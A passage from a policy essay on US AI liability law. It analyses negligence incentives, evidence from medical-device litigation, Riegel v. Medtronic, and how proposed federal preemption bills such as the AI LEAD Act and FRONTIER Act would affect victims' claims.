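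Under negligence law, spending $50 million on precautions might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. If a jury would certainly find the developer careless for spending only $10 million, the developer prefers to spend $50 million as long as the chance of still being found careless is below 40%. Spending $200 million is best for society, but the developer wouldn't do so even if it guaranteed complete immunity. On these figures, negligence law improves on strict liability but still leaves the developer spending far too little on precautions.

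Punitive damages could make up for victims who never win, if courts set the right amount. A traditional formula divides the damages by the chance of liability. With lenient juries, that chance is 15% after standard care, so the formula would multiply damages by almost seven, and the developer would switch from no care to extra care. Multiplying them by anything from two to five would lead it to take standard care. Calfee and Craswell proved that the traditional multiplier is always too large when a negligent firm has to pay for the entire harm.

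Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distrusts tort suits more generally. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he compares them to a casino in which a few lucky litigants win large sums. He also argues that liability only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. For ordinary harms, he proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers, and that developers receive a shield from tort claims in return. As a possible compromise, he suggests a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they follow industry best practice.

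The contracts would suit business customers better than bystanders. Ball says they could include compensation for third parties, but the hospital patients and warehouse owners in the earlier examples would have no say in the terms.

In the table's example, a safe harbour would correct the developer's level of care only with harsh juries. The developer would then switch from extra care to standard care, which would cost $3 million with no risk of liability. With lenient juries, it would still take no care, because that costs only $2.5 million. The safe harbour works only if developers outside it expect to pay for the harm they cause.

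### Evidence from medical devices

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used changes in state law between 1985 and 2005 to study how caps on non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain and suffering, affect innovation in medical devices. The caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits less had less reason to buy devices that reduce risk. The effect was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery, and did not appear in non-medical measuring instruments.

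Liability had the opposite effect when it fell on suppliers. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied it with a polymer. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes how suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market. Patenting of other kinds of implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or producing the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

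An AI developer could easily be in DuPont's position. It may be the only defendant that can pay, as in the warehouse fires, and it might respond by refusing to supply small firms in risky fields. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for this problem.

Actual lawsuits seem to have had narrower effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, a period that included 37 large litigations comprising 215,483 individual cases. During a litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products in the affected category. New product introductions recovered soon afterwards, patenting did not slow, and the devices introduced later were safer.

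Immunity from lawsuits also changes behaviour. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against makers of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) reports that approvals then rose in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones.

These studies are good evidence that firms respond to liability, but weaker evidence of how they respond to uncertainty about it. They mostly measure responses to changes in how much liability firms face, and they count patents and new products more often than precautions. Device makers also work under a federal safety regulator, and their products usually injure the patients who use them, whereas an AI model can harm people who never used it. The study of implant suppliers is probably the closest match, because those suppliers feared claims whose size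 they could not predict.

There is little direct evidence of how uncertain liability affects AI developers' precautions, and most of it is anecdotal. Ball quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the development of the law may be the biggest limit on AI's power. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. The lawsuits over suicides may have prompted this monitoring, but bad publicity or new state laws on companion chatbots could also explain it.

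## How to judge a federal liability standard or preemption bill

Congress could replace much of this state law. Its members and the White House have proposed several ways to do so since 2025, but Congress had enacted none of them as of early December 2026. Five questions about a bill's text are useful for judging what the four warehouse owners could collect under it. Whether the bill would "preempt state AI laws", the usual focus of news reports, reveals little about that.

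1. Does it displace only state statutes and regulations, or common-law claims such as negligence too?
2. Does it set a minimum that states may exceed, or a maximum?
3. Does it give injured people a federal right to sue?
4. Does it settle the disputed points: whether a model is a product, who pays for misuse and how to share the fault?
5. Who applies the standard, and for how long?

A sponsor could advertise either of two very different bills as the end of the state patchwork. The first would abolish every state statute written for AI but leave tort claims alone. The developer in the warehouse example would still owe nothing in Maryland and $9 million in Massachusetts on a negligence claim, because those states' fault-sharing rules are not AI laws. The second would bar the tort claims and put nothing in their place. The developer would be certain that it owed nothing, and the owners would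 bear the whole $40 million loss.

### What happens when Congress displaces tort claims

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York tort law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through its strictest review. A 1976 federal statute barred states from imposing any "requirement" on such a device that differed from or added to the federal requirements.

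In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that a tort duty counts as a requirement, so the statute blocked the suit. The statute gave patients no federal right to damages in exchange. They can still sue under state law if a manufacturer broke the federal rules, but they can't argue that a careful manufacturer would have done more than those rules required.

Device makers had to pass a demanding review to get this protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed similar claims over a pacemaker part that had reached the market through a much lighter federal process. No federal statute requires approval of an AI model before its release, so a bill that gave AI developers the same protection today would protect them without a comparable review.

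A preemption bill's effect depends heavily on its exact wording. A federal boat safety statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on certain subjects, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that those words did not cover a common-law claim over a missing propeller guard. A savings clause, which is meant to preserve specified state laws or claims, does not always do so. The federal car safety statute provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt" anyone from common-law liability. In 2000 the Court still barred a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* would strike the words "does not exempt", and its stated purpose is to stop common-law suits from supplanting the federal standards.

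### Which claims the AI proposals would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have produced the most detailed preemption proposals. Their draft Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts at 269 pages, came out in June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, is mainly about liability.

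| Question | AI LEAD Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces tort claims? | Only where they conflict with it | No | Probably not |
| May states go further? | Yes | Not on model development | Not on three safety subjects |
| Federal right to sue for victims? | Yes | No | No |
| Settles the disputed points? | Product status, and parts of the others | No | No |
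| Who applies it? | Federal judges and juries | Commerce Department, auditors, attorneys general | Commerce Department, auditors, attorneys general |
| For how long? | No end date | Preemption ends after three years | No end date for preemption |

The June draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive. Passing the draft would therefore not change the warehouse owners' legal position.

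The draft could even make a few cases harder to predict. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably look at what a state law does rather than how its drafters labelled it. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On the same reasoning, Bullock expects the draft to preempt Colorado's 2026 AI law, one of the few state rules that clarify who pays. California's ban on the autonomy defence seems less likely to be preempted, since it governs what defendants may argue in court.

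The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It bars states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the introduced bill as preempting state laws on AI development for three years, but that provision was in the June draft. The July bill's preemption section has neither that broad scope nor an expiry date.

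The bill also lacks the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies, and it displaces any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas. After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that a verdict punishing it for hiding test results is such a requirement. Victims would have the stronger argument, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence law. Adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims would avoid the dispute.

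White House policy has been less consistent. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal state tort law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that under the White House's March 2026 framework, Congress would bar states from regulating AI development, which the framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would preserve laws of general applicability. The framework would also stop states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models.

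If Congress applied that last rule to tort claims, the patients injured by the computer worm could sue only the criminal, who has no money. The warehouse owners might keep their claims, because the service firm was careless but may not have broken any law. A bill based on the framework would have to specify which principle takes priority when a general law such as negligence makes a developer liable for someone else's crime.

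By October the administration was presenting liability as an alternative to regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability laws to new rules. Liability is hard to rely on for safety if developers are exempt from much of the liability for misuse.

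### What a federal right to sue would settle

The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a product with a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer was careful. The bill classifies AI systems as products and covers financial injury, so the hospital that only lost bookings could have a claim. Contract terms that waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

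The bill only partly settles when developers are liable for misuse. A developer can be liable for a product that is dangerous when someone misuses it in a "reasonably foreseeable" manner. The hospital patients would still have to persuade a jury that the worm was foreseeable, and RAND called foreseeability a pliable concept.

The bill is weakest on fault sharing. It makes a deployer liable as a developer only if the deployer substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and the service firm in the warehouse example probably did neither. The bill does not specify whether the developer then bears the firm's 50% share of the fault. Where both companies are liable, each is "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused, which is not what the term normally means. The bill also has no rule on the victim's own fault, so a court would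 have to decide whether the ignored reminder matters.

Depending on how courts filled these gaps, an owner who proved a defect might collect $4 million, $9 million or the full $10 million. Federal appeals courts could settle the question for their regions, and the Supreme Court could settle it for the country, which it can't do for state tort law. If the courts chose $9 million, the developer would owe $36 million across the four states instead of the $17 million it now owes for negligence.

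That would bring Maryland up to the level of Massachusetts, but it would not cap liability anywhere. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* displaces only conflicting state law and lets states give stronger protection, so victims could often add state claims to the federal one. It also applies to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, so a developer would face new liability for models it had already released.

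Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 has a similar structure. It would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm and preempt some state AI rules, while letting states provide stronger protections. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) warns that the draft's savings clause may leave much general state law standing despite the goal of one federal rulebook. The draft would also repeal Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Repeal would remove a federal defence that some developers might otherwise try. The draft would add a broad federal standard to the state ones developers already face.

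Two proposals from October 2026 focus on AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Easier lawsuits would help the warehouse owners, but they would make liability more predictable only if the new rules also settled how much of the loss the developer must pay.

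### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

No liability rule can make a developer with $5 billion pay for a $200 billion disaster. Safety regulation may prevent such a disaster, and the FRONTIER Act relies on it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Violating a suspension order would cost up to $10 million per day.

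The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The warehouse fires, at $40 million, fall far below the property threshold, so tort law would still have to cover them.

Regulation and liability can also support each other. Illinois requires audits of AI developers, but the developers choose and pay the auditors. Bullock thinks that competition for their business will reward lenient auditors, and that only the uncertain prospect of tort suits will discourage developers from hiring them. The June draft would have the Commerce Department license auditors and set standards for their work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, it would also make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Victims of a bankrupt developer could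 then not recover their losses from a careless auditor.

The AI LEAD Act offers a way to connect the two systems. If a product breaks an applicable safety rule, the bill treats it as defective with respect to the risks the rule targets. Complying with the rule counts in the developer's favour but does not guarantee a win. If Congress passed both bills, developers could learn some of what courts would hold them liable for before releasing a model, and victims would keep the kind of claims that patients lost under *Riegel*.

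### The case for one national rule and the case against it

A developer usually trains one model and releases it everywhere, so it can't easily take one level of care for Maryland and another for Massachusetts. It still has to pay lawyers to work out each state's rules, and victims with identical losses receive different amounts because their warehouses were in different states. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues more broadly that a clear national framework can protect Americans and support innovation.

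Bullock opposes the June draft's preemption but gives a more practical reason for federal action. He argues that the federal government has far more staff, expertise and legal authority to regulate complex technology than any state, and that it needs to start building its capacity before a crisis. His argument supports federal safety rules more than federal tort law, which judges and juries can apply without a new agency.

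Opponents of preemption can point out that states have acted faster than Congress and have differed less than the word "patchwork" suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most ambitious AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Bullock describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. He fears that broad preemption would block laws that states would pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become clearer, and could lock in a federal rule that soon proves too weak. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

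Differences between state laws also produce evidence about the laws' effects. Galasso and Luo could measure how damage caps affected medical devices because some states had adopted caps and others had not. If Congress imposed a single rule, researchers could no longer make that comparison, and a mistake in the rule would affect the whole country.

These arguments are stronger for some parts of tort law than for others. A federal rule on whether AI systems count as products, or on how parties share fault, would remove some of the largest differences in the warehouse example, and there is little left to learn from letting states differ on these questions. What counts as careful testing of a new model is much less settled, and a federal standard written in 2027 could be out of date before the first appeal.

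### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group ARI welcomed some changes from the June draft but still objected to the preemption clause.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz in September, but they had not released its text. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed preempting state law with a weak federal standard. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October, on the same day as Trahan's CLAIM Act draft.

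Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. The change probably helps proposals that expand victims' rights and hurts those that would displace tort claims without a substitute. But President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Roll Call reported that in September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed new restrictions on AI companies.

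### Uniformity without preemption

State courts could also converge without Congress. The American Law Institute began its project on civil liability for AI in 2024, and a state's highest court could adopt one of the resulting principles in a single decision. In 1965 the Institute published a rule of strict liability for defective products, and most states adopted it over the next two decades. Far fewer courts have accepted its later proposal to stop considering foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Few courts have committed themselves on AI liability yet, which makes it easier for them to follow the Institute but also gives the Institute fewer decisions to build on.

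Most states let at least some federal courts send an open question of state law to the state's highest court. An answer on whether an AI model is a product would settle that question in the state, possibly years before an ordinary appeal reached the court.

Legislatures can also copy one another, as California, New York and Illinois did with their transparency rules. They could do the same for fault sharing, where the differences in the warehouse example are largest. But few states have followed the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, which a national commission proposed in 1977.
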